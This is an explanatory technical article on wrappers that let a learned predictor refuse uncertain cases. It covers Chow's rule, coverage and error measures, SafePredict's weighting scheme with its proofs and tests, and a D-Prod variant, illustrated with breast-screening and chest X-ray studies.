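# Safe prediction with a refusal option: how a wrapper keeps a learned predictor from doing much worse than a safe default

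## What does a refusal option do, and what is a prediction compared with?

A refusal option lets a prediction system withhold its answer on some cases and leave them to a fallback, usually a person. For example, between July 2021 and February 2023, twelve sites in the German breast-screening programme used software in which a neural network scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray) for signs of cancer. The software tags an examination as normal when the score is very low, and raises an alert when the score is very high but the radiologist has found nothing. It gives no label to examinations in between. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported that the software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists remained responsible for reading every examination,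 and 45 of those tagged normal ended in a confirmed cancer.

The network here is the *base predictor*, a learned model that on its own would give an answer on every scan. The *wrapper* is the procedure that turns the network's score into either a label or a *refusal*, which means giving no prediction on that case. The literature also calls this "abstention" or "rejection". Refused cases go to the *safe default*, a fallback whose loss the user knows or has accepted in advance. In this programme, the safe default is the radiologists' ordinary reading. The user also chooses a *target error rate*, written ε, which is the error rate they will tolerate. A user who accepts one wrong answer in twenty sets ε = 0.05.

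A wrapper leaves the base predictor unchanged and works from its outputs or past record, so it can be used with almost any model. Other designs build refusal into the model and train both together. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that joint training can give better results but requires detailed knowledge of the predictor and sometimes a new learning algorithm.

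Whether a prediction is worth releasing depends on how the default would have done on the same case. A base predictor that is worse than the default on average can still be useful on some cases. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier version of the German software on past scans from two sites that had supplied no training data. Alone, the network found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for a single radiologist, and cleared fewer of the healthy women. When the network decided only the cases with extreme scores and the radiologist decided the rest, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone, with slightly fewer false alarms. The study simulated this combination, assuming that radiologists accept every confident call, and the software's vendor paid for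 it.

### Coverage, selective risk and joint error

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the wrapper releases a prediction. *Selective risk* is the error rate among released predictions only. *Joint error* is the share of all cases, refused ones included, on which the wrapper releases a prediction that turns out wrong. Take an invented base predictor that is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases, and put four different wrappers around it:

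| Wrapper | Released | Released and wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Selects badly | 200 | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Selects well | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

Joint error equals coverage times selective risk, so it is never larger than selective risk, but it can be much smaller. The wrapper that selects badly halves the bare predictor's joint error, from 20% to 10%, even though half the answers it gives are wrong.

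*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends selective risk for telling a patient how far to trust a prediction that the system has already released. For developers comparing whole systems across many thresholds, it recommends joint error, which it calls "generalized risk", because this measure counts undetected failures as a share of all cases that enter the system. "Error rate" can mean either measure in this literature, so readers should check whether errors are divided by released predictions or by all cases.

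In the German study, if only the "normal" tags count as released predictions, the selective risk was 45 in 262,055, or about 1 in 5,800, and the joint error was about 1 in 10,000. Both are lower bounds, because the 45 excludes cancers that both the network and the radiologists missed. The rates are also low partly because cancer is rare. Screening found 2,881 cancers, so tagging every scan as normal would have been wrong for only 0.6% of scans by the same count. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) makes the general point that a pooled selective risk can be small even when the error rate is large within a class that receives few decisions.

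### Chow's rule

The theory of refusal began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated the task as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, refusals and correct readings, and assumed that the statistics of the noise were known. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimal refusal rule and a general relation between the error rate and the refusal rate. Work on refusal continued over the following decades, and Hendrickx and colleagues attribute the recent revival of interest to the spread of machine learning into applications where mistakes have serious consequences.

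The wrapper should answer only when the expected loss from answering is no greater than the loss from refusing. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a refusal a loss of c, and a correct answer a loss of 0. If the most probable class has probability p, predicting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The wrapper should therefore answer only when 1 − p ≤ c, which means p must be at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. At p = 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, which is less than 0.1, so the wrapper should answer. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2, so it should refuse.

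A toy problem in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) illustrates how reducing errors lowers coverage. Its figures fit a setup in which each case is a random number x, uniform between 0 and 1, and x is also the probability that the case belongs to class 1. Answering everything produces 25% errors. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the wrapper answers when x is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which gives 20% coverage, 5% selective risk and 1% joint error. The average loss per case is 0.09 (0.01 from errors and 0.08 from refusals), against 0.10 for refusing everything and 0.25 for answering everything. The optimal rule improves only slightly on the default of refusing everything because most of the cases are hard. The highest possible coverage at a joint error of ε is 2√ε, so cutting the joint error to a quarter halves the coverage.

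The cost c is often hard to state, since a missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compared Chow's formulation with two that don't require c. A user can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. They proved that if the distribution of the data is known, all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. The wrapper releases cases whose probability of error is below a threshold and, where necessary, uses a random draw for cases exactly at the threshold. This threshold can be higher than the cap on selective risk. In the toy problem, a 5% cap allows the wrapper to release cases with up to a 10% chance of error, because easier cases lower the average.

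All of this requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A neural network outputs numbers that look like probabilities but may not match how often its predictions are correct. Suppose predictions with a stated probability of 0.95 are correct only 80% of the time. With c = 0.1, the rule releases them all at an average loss of 0.2 each, twice the loss from refusing, so the wrapper does worse than the default it was meant to improve on. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

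*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold each one falls on. With c = 0.2, for example, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. Estimating the correct side is hardest for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish refusal for ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, from refusal for novelty, where a broken sensor or a new kind of patient produces an input far from the training examples. Chow's rule handles ambiguity, but it can fail to refuse a novel input because the estimated probability may be high even with little data to support it.

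### Three kinds of guarantee

Methods that don't use the true probabilities provide guarantees instead of optimality. These guarantees bound different quantities and rely on different assumptions.

Some methods bound the long-run error rate on any sequence of data. The wrapper in *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) is one of these. It releases predictions more or less often depending on the base predictor's record so far. *SafePredict* defines a wrapper as *valid* if the expected number of errors among released predictions, divided by the expected number of released predictions, is at most ε in the limit as that second number grows. The definition uses expected numbers because the wrapper decides at random, with some probability, whether to release each prediction. More loosely, validity means that the error rate of released predictions stays at or below ε, either exactly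 or in the long run, depending on the method. A limit alone does not bound the error rate over the first hundred predictions, so it also matters how far the rate can rise above ε along the way.

Other methods use past data to certify an error rate. The user chooses a confidence threshold using *calibration data*, which are labelled cases not used in training. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the threshold must keep selective risk at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the calibration sample is misleading. Among the thresholds that pass, the best is the one with the highest coverage. *Learn then Test* (2021) certifies such thresholds with an exact binomial test. Conformal prediction uses past cases in a related way to bound the error of sets of possible answers.

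The remaining kind of guarantee caps the total loss relative to the default. *Regret* is a learner's total loss minus that of a fixed comparator over the same cases. The comparator may be the safe default or the base predictor, and the choice changes the regret. If each released error adds a loss of 1 and each refusal adds ε = 0.05, the default, which refuses all 1,000 cases in the table, has a total loss of 50. The wrapper that selects well makes 30 errors and 400 refusals, which also gives a loss of 50, so its regret against the default is zero. The wrapper that selects badly has a loss of 100 from errors and 40 from refusals, so its regret is 90.

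With these charges, the regret equals the number of released errors minus ε times the number of released predictions. So if the regret is at most R, the error rate among released predictions is at most ε plus R divided by the number released. This bound is weaker when the wrapper releases few predictions. With R = 10, the error rate can exceed ε by up to five percentage points over 200 released predictions, but by at most a tenth of a point over 10,000.

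### Why an error guarantee needs a coverage figure

A wrapper that refuses everything satisfies every guarantee above. It meets any error target because it releases no errors, and its regret against the default is zero because it is the default. A claim of "at most 5% errors" is therefore uninformative without the share of cases answered. Kocak and colleagues build a "dummy" predictor that always refuses into their method as the alternative to the base predictor.

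No wrapper can guarantee both a low error rate and high coverage for every base predictor. If the base predictor guesses at random between two equally likely classes, no selection of its answers can be expected to reach a 5% error rate, and refusal is the right response. Kocak and colleagues accordingly state their coverage result, which they call efficiency, only for base predictors that perform well enough. Coverage can be estimated and certified on past data, but *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that earlier certificates for selective risk did not certify the acceptance probability at the same time.

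In applications the price can be high. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, reviewed systems that would report clear chest X-rays without a radiologist and pass on the rest. With thresholds strict enough to catch over 99% of abnormal images, the studies they cite cleared between 28% and 67% of the normal ones. Every other normal image would still need a human reader. (In the United Kingdom all of them do for now, since the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report.)

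### Assumptions about the data

Data are *independent and identically distributed* if every case comes from the same fixed population and no case affects another. Scans picked at random from a very large archive come close. The certified thresholds described above depend on this assumption for both the calibration data and future cases.

A weaker condition is that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when their order changes. If someone shuffles an archive of 1,000 scans and draws them one by one, every order is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each draw changes which scans remain. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Standard conformal methods need only exchangeability, but that still rules out a trend, where late cases differ from early ones.

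The analyst assumes nothing about *adversarial* data. The population may drift, errors may come in runs, or an opponent who knows the wrapper's procedure may pick the next case. Hospitals rarely face such an opponent, but Nash and colleagues list changes in patients, imaging hardware and diagnostic criteria among the ordinary reasons a medical model gets worse after deployment. A guarantee for adversarial data covers these changes too. The wrapper must receive the true outcomes as it runs, because a good record on past cases no longer implies anything about the next one. A guarantee is still possible because a refusal incurs the same loss whatever the data turn out to be.

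## How can a wrapper guarantee an error rate without assumptions about the data?

SafePredict counts the base predictor's errors against the number the user would tolerate, and releases predictions more often while the count is in the predictor's favour. Kocak and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in 2017, and a revised version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Some earlier online methods also made no assumption about the data, but they supposed that a known set of predictors contained one that never errs, or one that errs at most a fixed number of times. SafePredict works with any base predictor. It requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the wrapper learns the true outcome of every case, including the cases it refused. (*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies refusal when only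 part of this feedback arrives.)

### Two experts, one of which always refuses

The method builds on exponential weighting, which Littlestone and Warmuth, and separately Vovk, introduced around 1990 for combining the advice of several "experts". An expert can be a person, a model or a fixed rule. Each expert has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. In every round, the algorithm picks one expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows its advice. When the outcome arrives, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. The larger the *learning rate* η, the more a single loss reduces the weight.

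SafePredict uses only two experts. One is the base predictor, and the other is the dummy, which refuses every case and incurs a loss of ε each time. With that charge, refusing costs as much on average as following a predictor that errs at exactly the target rate. Write p for the base predictor's weight, which is also the probability that the wrapper releases the next prediction. A round then has three steps:

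1. The base predictor makes a prediction, and the wrapper releases it with probability p.
2. The true outcome arrives. The wrapper records a loss of 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, whether or not it released the prediction.
3. The wrapper multiplies p by e^(−η × loss) and 1 − p by e^(−ηε), and rescales both.

The rescaling cancels out of the ratio p/(1 − p), the odds of predicting. Each round therefore multiplies the odds by e^(η(ε − loss)), which means that it adds η(ε − loss) to their logarithm. Adding up t rounds gives a closed form:

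log-odds of predicting = starting log-odds + η(εt − total loss so far)

The term εt is the number of errors that a predictor with error rate ε would have made by now. The odds are above their starting value if the base predictor has made fewer errors than that, and below it if it has made more. At ε = 0.05, a correct answer adds 0.05η to the log-odds and an error subtracts 0.95η, so one error cancels 19 correct answers. The table shows an invented run with η = 0.5 and even starting odds.

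| Rounds | Base predictor | Log-odds afterwards | Probability of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1–2 | Two correct | 0.050 | 51.2% |
| 3 | Wrong | −0.425 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Correct | −0.400 | 40.1% |
| 5 | Wrong | −0.875 | 29.4% |
| 6–40 | 35 correct | 0 | 50.0% |
| 41–160 | 120 correct | 3.000 | 95.3% |
| 161 | Wrong | 2.525 | 92.6% |

After round 40 the predictor has made two errors in 40 cases, which is exactly 5%, and the odds are even again.

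The update does not depend on the case at hand, so SafePredict picks out periods in which the predictor has been doing well rather than easy cases, as Chow's rule and confidence thresholds do. If a predictor is wrong on a steady 10% of cases and ε is 5%, the wrapper will eventually refuse nearly everything, even if half of the cases are easy and a confidence threshold could find them.

The guarantee requires the random choice in step 1. Kocak and colleagues allow an opponent who picks each new case knowing the whole history and the current value of p, but not the result of the draw. An opponent who knew the result could make the predictor wrong on exactly the released cases, so no wrapper that released anything could keep its error rate low. If the rule had no random draw, an opponent who knew it could work out each decision in advance.

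### Why the ordinary regret bound is too weak

Exponential weighting already comes with a guarantee. Over T rounds and with a suitable η, its expected total loss exceeds the dummy's by at most √(T log(1/w)/2), where w is the dummy's starting weight and log is the natural logarithm. This holds for any sequence of losses. As before, dividing a cap on the regret by the number of released predictions gives a cap on how far their error rate can exceed ε. If T* is the expected number of released predictions, the error rate among them is at most

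ε + √(T log(1/w)/2)/T*

The numerator grows with the total number of cases, but the denominator counts only the released ones, so the bound is weak when few cases are released. With T = 50,000 and w = ½, the numerator is about 132. The error rate can then exceed ε by at most about half a percentage point if the wrapper releases half the cases, but by as much as 66 points if it releases only 200, which makes the bound useless. If T* grows more slowly than √T, the bound gets worse as the run goes on, so it can't establish validity.

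Kocak and colleagues replaced T with a quantity that stays small when the wrapper releases little. Let V* be the sum of p(1 − p) over all rounds, which is the variance of the number of released predictions. With the best choice of η, and for any ε below ½, the error rate of released predictions is at most

ε + 2(1 − ε)√(V* log(1/w))/T*

Since p(1 − p) is never more than p, V* is never more than T*. The excess over ε therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T*, however many cases the wrapper refused. In the example with 200 released predictions, the possible excess falls from 66 points to about 11. With 25,000 releases out of 50,000, however, the new bound allows an excess of up to 0.7 points, slightly more than the ordinary bound does.

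### How the proof works

The proof compares two ways of averaging the experts' losses in a round. The first is the expected loss, p × loss + (1 − p) × ε. The second, the *mix loss* m, is defined by

e^(−ηm) = p e^(−η × loss) + (1 − p) e^(−ηε)

The right-hand side is the number by which the algorithm divides when it rescales the weights. Multiplying these numbers over all rounds makes the intermediate weights cancel. If M is the total mix loss and L the base predictor's total loss, what remains is

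e^(−ηM) = (1 − w) e^(−ηL) + w e^(−ηεT)

Both terms on the right are positive, so the left side is at least w e^(−ηεT). Taking logarithms gives M ≤ εT + log(1/w)/η. The total mix loss M therefore exceeds the dummy's loss εT by at most log(1/w)/η, however badly the base predictor does.

The second step limits the gap between the expected loss and the mix loss. Kocak and colleagues use a lemma from *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), which bounds the gap in one round in terms of the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights. With two experts the variance is p(1 − p)(loss − ε)², so the gap is at most η(1 − ε)²p(1 − p). The gap almost vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1, because the wrapper is then nearly certain to follow one expert. Summed over all rounds, the gap is at most η(1 − ε)²V*.

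Putting the two steps together and removing the refusal charges gives

expected released errors ≤ εT* + log(1/w)/η + η(1 − ε)²V*

A larger η reduces the second term and increases the third. The best η makes both equal to (1 − ε)√(V* log(1/w)), and dividing by T* gives the bound.

The preprint and the revised version state the same constants. Both misprint one line of the proof, dividing by (1 − ε)² where the preceding line requires multiplying by it. Kocak's thesis defence slides, *Reliable Online Prediction with Refuse Option*, have the correct form. Both versions also state the result for every positive η, which is too broad, because the variance lemma in the form they use requires η(1 − ε) to be below about 1.79. For example, with w = 0.01 and η = 10, a single wrong answer violates the inequality above. This restriction doesn't matter in practice, because the recommended η always satisfies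 it with the starting weight of ½ that Kocak and colleagues use.

### Setting the learning rate

The best η is √(log(1/w)/V*)/(1 − ε), but V* is known only once the run is over. Kocak and colleagues therefore use the *doubling trick*, a standard device in online learning. The wrapper starts with a small guess for V*, sets η as if the guess were right, and keeps a running sum of p(1 − p). When the sum exceeds the guess, the wrapper doubles the guess, divides η by √2, and resets p and the sum to their starting values.

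Each block of rounds between resets contributes an excess proportional to the square root of its guess. The guesses double, so these square roots form a geometric series whose sum is at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4, times its last term. The price of not knowing V* is thus a factor of 3.4 on the excess. (Strictly, the proof needs roughly V* + 2 where the theorem has V*, since the last block may end early. This matters only when V* is tiny.)

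With ε = 0.05 and w = ½, the excess is then at most 5.4√V*/T*. In the worst case, V* is close to T*, and the bound allows an excess of 17 percentage points after 1,000 released predictions, 5.4 points after 10,000 and 1.7 points after 100,000. The worst case arises when the wrapper releases only a small fraction of the predictions in a very long stream. For a good predictor, p stays near 1 and V* is far smaller. If V* is 100 after 10,000 releases, the allowed excess is about half a percentage point.

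The revised version adds a second way to set η. The wrapper recalculates η in every round from the losses so far and never resets, which keeps the excess to at most 25/T* + 4√V*/T*. With the same ε and w, this bound is smaller than the first once V* exceeds about 320.

### When refusals stay finite

Kocak and colleagues prove that the expected number of refusals is finite, even over an endless run, if the base predictor's long-run error rate is strictly below ε. By the closed form, the chance of refusing after t cases is at most the starting odds of refusing times e^(−η(εt − total loss)). This bound shrinks geometrically if the predictor's error rate stays below ε by a fixed margin. For example, with ε = 5%, η = 0.1, even starting odds and errors spread evenly at a rate of 2.5%, the chance is at most e^(−0.0025t), so the expected number of refusals is at most about 400, however long the run.

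The result must also hold when η changes. A finite number of refusals keeps V* finite, so for a steady predictor the resets eventually stop and η settles at a positive value. The revised paper asserts that the theorem also holds with the doubling trick but omits the details for lack of space.

A finite number of refusals can still be large. In one simulation with ε = 0.05, the base predictor had a steady error rate of 4.5%, which met the target, but the wrapper still refused about 20,000 of 50,000 cases. When the margin is this small, p stays near ½ for a long time, V* builds up, and the wrapper repeatedly resets with a lower η.

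### Weight-shifting for a predictor that recovers

The closed form weights every past error equally, so the chance of releasing a prediction recovers slowly when a poor predictor improves. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and that the predictor errs on 15% of the first 5,000 cases and on 2.5% of the next 5,000. After the first 5,000 cases, it has made 750 errors, 500 more than the target allows. With η = 0.1, the log-odds have dropped by 50, and the chance of releasing a prediction is effectively zero. The next 5,000 cases raise the log-odds by only 12.5. It would take another 15,000 cases at a 2.5% error rate to return them to their starting value.

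Kocak and colleagues fix this by moving a small share α of the dummy's weight to the base predictor after every update. This changes p to α + (1 − α)p, so p never falls below α. They adapted the idea from fixed share, an older algorithm that gives every expert an equal small portion of the total weight in each round. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) proves a bound for the fixed-share update that holds for every sequence of losses, against a comparator that may change over time.

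In the example, α = 0.001, so p is still at least 0.001 at the halfway point. After n further cases, the refusal probability is at most ((1 − α)/α) × e^(η(new losses − ε′n)), where ε′ = ε + α/η and new losses are those since the halfway point. This bound guarantees that the wrapper predicts at least half of the time after about 2,200 good cases.

Shifting loosens the error bound by replacing log(1/w) with log(1/w) + Tα + Tα². If α is a fixed number divided by T, the added terms stay bounded as T grows, and the wrapper remains valid. However, with α = 10/T and w = ½, the allowed excess is about four times as large as without shifting. To choose α, the user also has to know roughly how many cases are coming.

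### Tests on simulated losses

Kocak and colleagues first tested the wrapper without an actual predictor, using sequences of 50,000 randomly generated losses. The error rate was either constant or alternated between a low and a high level in blocks of equal length. They set ε = 0.05 and w = ½, and compared SafePredict with an oracle that knows the true error rate in each block and predicts only when that rate is at or below ε. The table gives results for seven of the twelve sequences that Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues list in *Supplementary Material*.

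| Base error rate | Changes | Oracle's coverage | Coverage, α = 0 | Coverage, α = 10/T | Error rate, α = 0 | Error rate, α = 10/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4.5% | 0 | 100% | 59.2% | 97.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| 2.5% / 10% | 5 | 50% | 19.9% | 60.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
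| 2.5% / 25% | 5 | 50% | 15.5% | 50.6% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 4.5% / 25% | 10 | 54.5% | 5.3% | 35.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Weight-shifting helped the wrapper resume predicting when the predictor recovered. When the predictor's error rate changed five times between 2.5% and 25%, weight-shifting raised coverage from 15.5% to 50.6%, and the wrapper's error rate stayed under the target. More frequent changes reduced coverage because the wrapper takes time to adjust after each one. In every sequence with any good stretches, the wrapper's error rate stayed below 5.4%.

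In the two rows with a steadily bad predictor, the wrapper released very few predictions, so it made few errors in total even though far more than 5% of the released predictions were wrong. At a base error rate of 25% and α = 10/T, it released about 100 predictions in 50,000 cases, and about 15 of those were wrong. These are early, small-scale results. Each row comes from one generated sequence, and the losses within a block were independent random draws, which are much easier to handle than the adversarial data that the theorem allows.

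### Tests on digits, reviews and news

The preprint's main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Kocak and colleagues took 10,000 digits in random order and relabelled those from the 5,001st on according to a random permutation, so that every 3 might count as a 7. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, as the base predictor and retrained it after every 100 digits. The target ε was 0.08 and α was 0.001.

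The experiment compared SafePredict with a confidence-based wrapper, which releases a prediction when the forest's confidence score exceeds a threshold. After every 100 digits, this wrapper used cross-validation on all past data to choose the lowest threshold that kept the error rate under ε. Before the relabelling, it had higher coverage than SafePredict because it could select the easy digits. Afterwards, its error rate exceeded ε, because a threshold chosen this way relies on past and future cases being exchangeable, and the relabelling broke that condition. SafePredict's error rate also rose, but stayed close to ε.

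The two wrappers work well together. The confidence-based wrapper filters the predictions first, and SafePredict then decides whether to release those that passed, ignoring the rest. This combination had almost as much coverage as the confidence-based wrapper alone before the change and remained valid after it, though with many more refusals. Another variant uses SafePredict's refusals to detect changes in the data. When SafePredict refuses more than half of the last 100 predictions that reached it, this variant discards all older data and retrains both the forest and the threshold. It had the highest coverage of the valid methods after the change.

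Kocak and colleagues reached the same conclusions on six other datasets, but they set each target at the error rate that a forest trained on 2,500 spare examples had achieved, so the targets were within the base predictor's reach. Permuting all the labels is also an extreme change, because it makes the old data misleading, and the confidence-based wrapper kept using that data. The test shows that such a wrapper can fail badly, but not how often it fails under the slower drift that is usual in deployed systems.

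The revised version repeated the comparison using neural networks on MNIST, IMDB film reviews and Reuters news items, with ε = 0.05 and the labels changed after every 2,000 cases. The confidence-based wrapper again exceeded the target error rate. This time it set its threshold using only the latest 200 cases, so old calibration data alone doesn't explain the failure. On Reuters, the base predictor never reached a 5% error rate, and SafePredict released an expected 16.44 predictions out of 10,000. The error rate among those predictions was far above the target.

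### What the guarantee leaves open

The Reuters result is consistent with the theorem, because with 16 releases and the parameters of that test, the bound allows an error rate above 100%. More generally, the revised definition of validity counts a wrapper as valid if the expected number of releases stays bounded as the run goes on, whatever the error rate among them. A user who sees only a few released predictions therefore has no assurance about any of them. The harm is also limited, since 16 releases contain at most 16 errors.

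Even for longer runs, the theorem bounds expected counts, not the errors that a user will observe. Across runs, the number of released errors minus ε times the number of releases has a standard deviation of at most (1 − ε)√V*. That is about 10 cases when V* is 100, comparable to the excess that the bound already allows. The bound also allows the expected surplus of errors over εT* to grow, in the worst case like √V*, whereas some other wrappers keep their total loss relative to the default within a constant.

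A different weakness is that a long good record delays the wrapper's response when the base predictor fails. Suppose the predictor answers 10,000 cases correctly at ε = 0.05 and then breaks completely. The correct answers have added 500η to the log-odds, and each error removes 0.95η, so the odds return to their starting point after 500/0.95, or about 526, consecutive errors, whatever the value of η. The wrapper releases almost all of those errors. A clinic with 100 cases a day would receive wrong answers for more than five days. By then the overall error rate is 526 in 10,526, or 5%, so the guarantee has held throughout.

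Kocak and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows directly from the closed form. The doubling trick shortens the run of errors somewhat, because each reset erases the record. In this example the resets end after about 2,000 cases, and the remaining 8,000 allow about 420 errors. The simulated tests show a milder version of this effect. In the sequence that alternated between 2.5% and 10%, the wrapper with α = 5/T released predictions for 66% of all cases, although the predictor met the target in only 50% of all cases. At least 8,000 of the released predictions therefore came from stretches in which the predictor's error rate was twice the target.

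One response is to cap p below 1. The error bound still holds, because the proof requires only that the dummy's weight never shrink faster than the update prescribes, and a cap makes that weight larger. With a cap of 0.99, the log-odds cannot rise above log 99, or about 4.6. If η is 0.1, each error removes 0.095, so even odds return after about 48 errors instead of 526. However, the wrapper then refuses at least one case in a hundred however good the predictor is, or about 90 extra refusals over the 10,000 correct answers. The protection also weakens on longer runs, because the steady refusals increase V*, which lowers the recommended η. After a million correct answers, the capped wrapper would return to even odds after about 580 consecutive errors, compared with about 52,600 without a cap.

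These figures also come from the update rule, not from Kocak and colleagues, and they depend on how the cap works. The published rule has a parameter β for the maximum prediction probability, which its designers set to 1 to maximize coverage. If β is a constant below 1, the rule multiplies p by β in every round, even when p is already low. With β = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this lowers p by about 1% per round, while a correct answer raises it by at most 0.5%, so p drifts down to its floor even if the predictor never errs. The cap must therefore lower p only when p would otherwise exceed it.

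A more general remedy is to require a guarantee on every stretch of the run, not just on the whole run. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) notes that fixed share already limits regret on every interval, but only to the order of √(T log T) for two experts, regardless of the interval's length. That is too loose to limit a burst of a few hundred errors in a long run. SafePredict's weight-shifting lacks even this protection against a sudden breakdown, because it moves weight only towards the base predictor. Stronger methods limit regret on an interval of length n to the order of √(n log T). *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) traces this result to work from 2015 and aims to refine it. Applied to the base predictor and the dummy, such a bound would limit the surplus of released errors in any bad stretch according to that stretch's length, however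 long the good record before it.

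## Can the total loss against the default be capped at a constant?

The total loss can be capped at a constant if the wrapper starts cautiously. Under SafePredict's bound, the expected number of released errors can exceed ε times the expected number of releases by an amount that grows, in the worst case, like √V*. A different update rule keeps this excess below 1.39 errors on any sequence of data, however long. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) derived the rule from an older algorithm, Prod, and credited Tong Zhang with the key modification. They wanted an online learning algorithm that does nearly as well as the best expert but never falls more than a constant behind a fixed alternative.

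### Prod with a special expert

Like exponential weighting, Prod gives each expert a weight and multiplies it by a factor after every round. The modified version, D-Prod, adds a special expert whose weight never changes, and judges every other expert by how much it beats the special one. In a wrapper, the special expert is the safe default and the only other expert is the base predictor. With a learning rate η of at most ½, the procedure is as follows:

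1. The default has weight 1 − η throughout. The predictor's weight, a, starts at η.
2. In each round, the wrapper follows the predictor with probability p = a/(a + 1 − η), and the default otherwise.
3. When the outcome arrives, the wrapper multiplies a by 1 + ηr, where r is the default's loss minus the predictor's loss.

The procedure works like betting with a limited stake. A gambler starts with one unit of money, sets aside 1 − η of it, and puts the rest in a betting account. In each round, she bets a fraction η of the account on the predictor beating the default. A bad run shrinks the account but cannot empty it, and she never bets the money she set aside, so she always has more than 1 − η left. The release probability p is the account's share of her total wealth. It approaches 1 only after her bets have won a lot of money, and by then most of what she risks is past winnings.

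To turn this into a bound, let W = a + 1 − η be the total wealth, which starts at 1. The wrapper's expected gain over the default in one round is pr, because it gains nothing when it follows the default. The update adds ηar to W, and a = pW, so it multiplies W by 1 + ηpr. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, the final wealth is at most e^(ηG), where G is the wrapper's total expected gain over the default. The final wealth is also at least 1 − η. Combining the two gives

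G ≥ ln(1 − η)/η

The wrapper's total loss therefore exceeds the default's by at most −ln(1 − η)/η, regardless of the number of rounds. This cap is about 1 for small η and rises to 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, at η = ½.

The other half of the guarantee concerns a good predictor. The final wealth is at least the final value of a, which is η times the product of all the factors 1 + ηr. For x ≥ −½, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². If D is the predictor's total lead over the default (the sum of r) and Q is the sum of r², then

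G ≥ D − ηQ − ln(1/η)/η

The wrapper's regret to the predictor, D − G, is thus at most ηQ + ln(1/η)/η. Q is at most T, the number of rounds, so setting η = √(ln T/T) makes this regret at most 1.5√(T ln T). Even-Dar and colleagues used a smaller η, of order 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T log T.

### The bound for refusal

To apply the rule to refusal, charge the default ε in every round, as SafePredict does. Dividing the cap by T*, the expected number of releases, shows as before that the error rate among released predictions is at most

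ε + 1.39/T*

Even-Dar and colleagues don't discuss refusal, but this corollary follows from their bound in one step. Like SafePredict, the wrapper needs the outcome of every case, including the ones it refuses.

With a constant cap, the error rate over 200 expected releases can exceed ε by at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 11 under SafePredict's bound with the best η. For 10,000 releases, the limits are 0.014 points and, in SafePredict's worst case, 1.6 points. The constant cap is still loose for a wrapper that rarely answers, because it allows an excess of almost nine points with 16 releases. SafePredict's disadvantage largely disappears when the predictor is clearly good and V* stays small.

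As with SafePredict, the cap applies only to expected counts. If the predictor errs on 2% of 10,000 cases, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.03, the random draws give the error count a standard deviation of about five, several times the cap.

### The price of a small stake

The predictor starts with a weight of only η, so the wrapper initially withholds most predictions, even from a good predictor. For T = 10,000, η = √(ln T/T) = 0.0303, and the log-odds of following the predictor start at −3.46. At ε = 0.05, each correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.00152 and each error lowers them by 0.0293. A predictor that errs on 2% of cases gains 0.00090 per round on average, so the wrapper takes about 3,850 rounds to reach a 50% release rate. Coverage over the whole run is about 61%, although the predictor met the target from the start.

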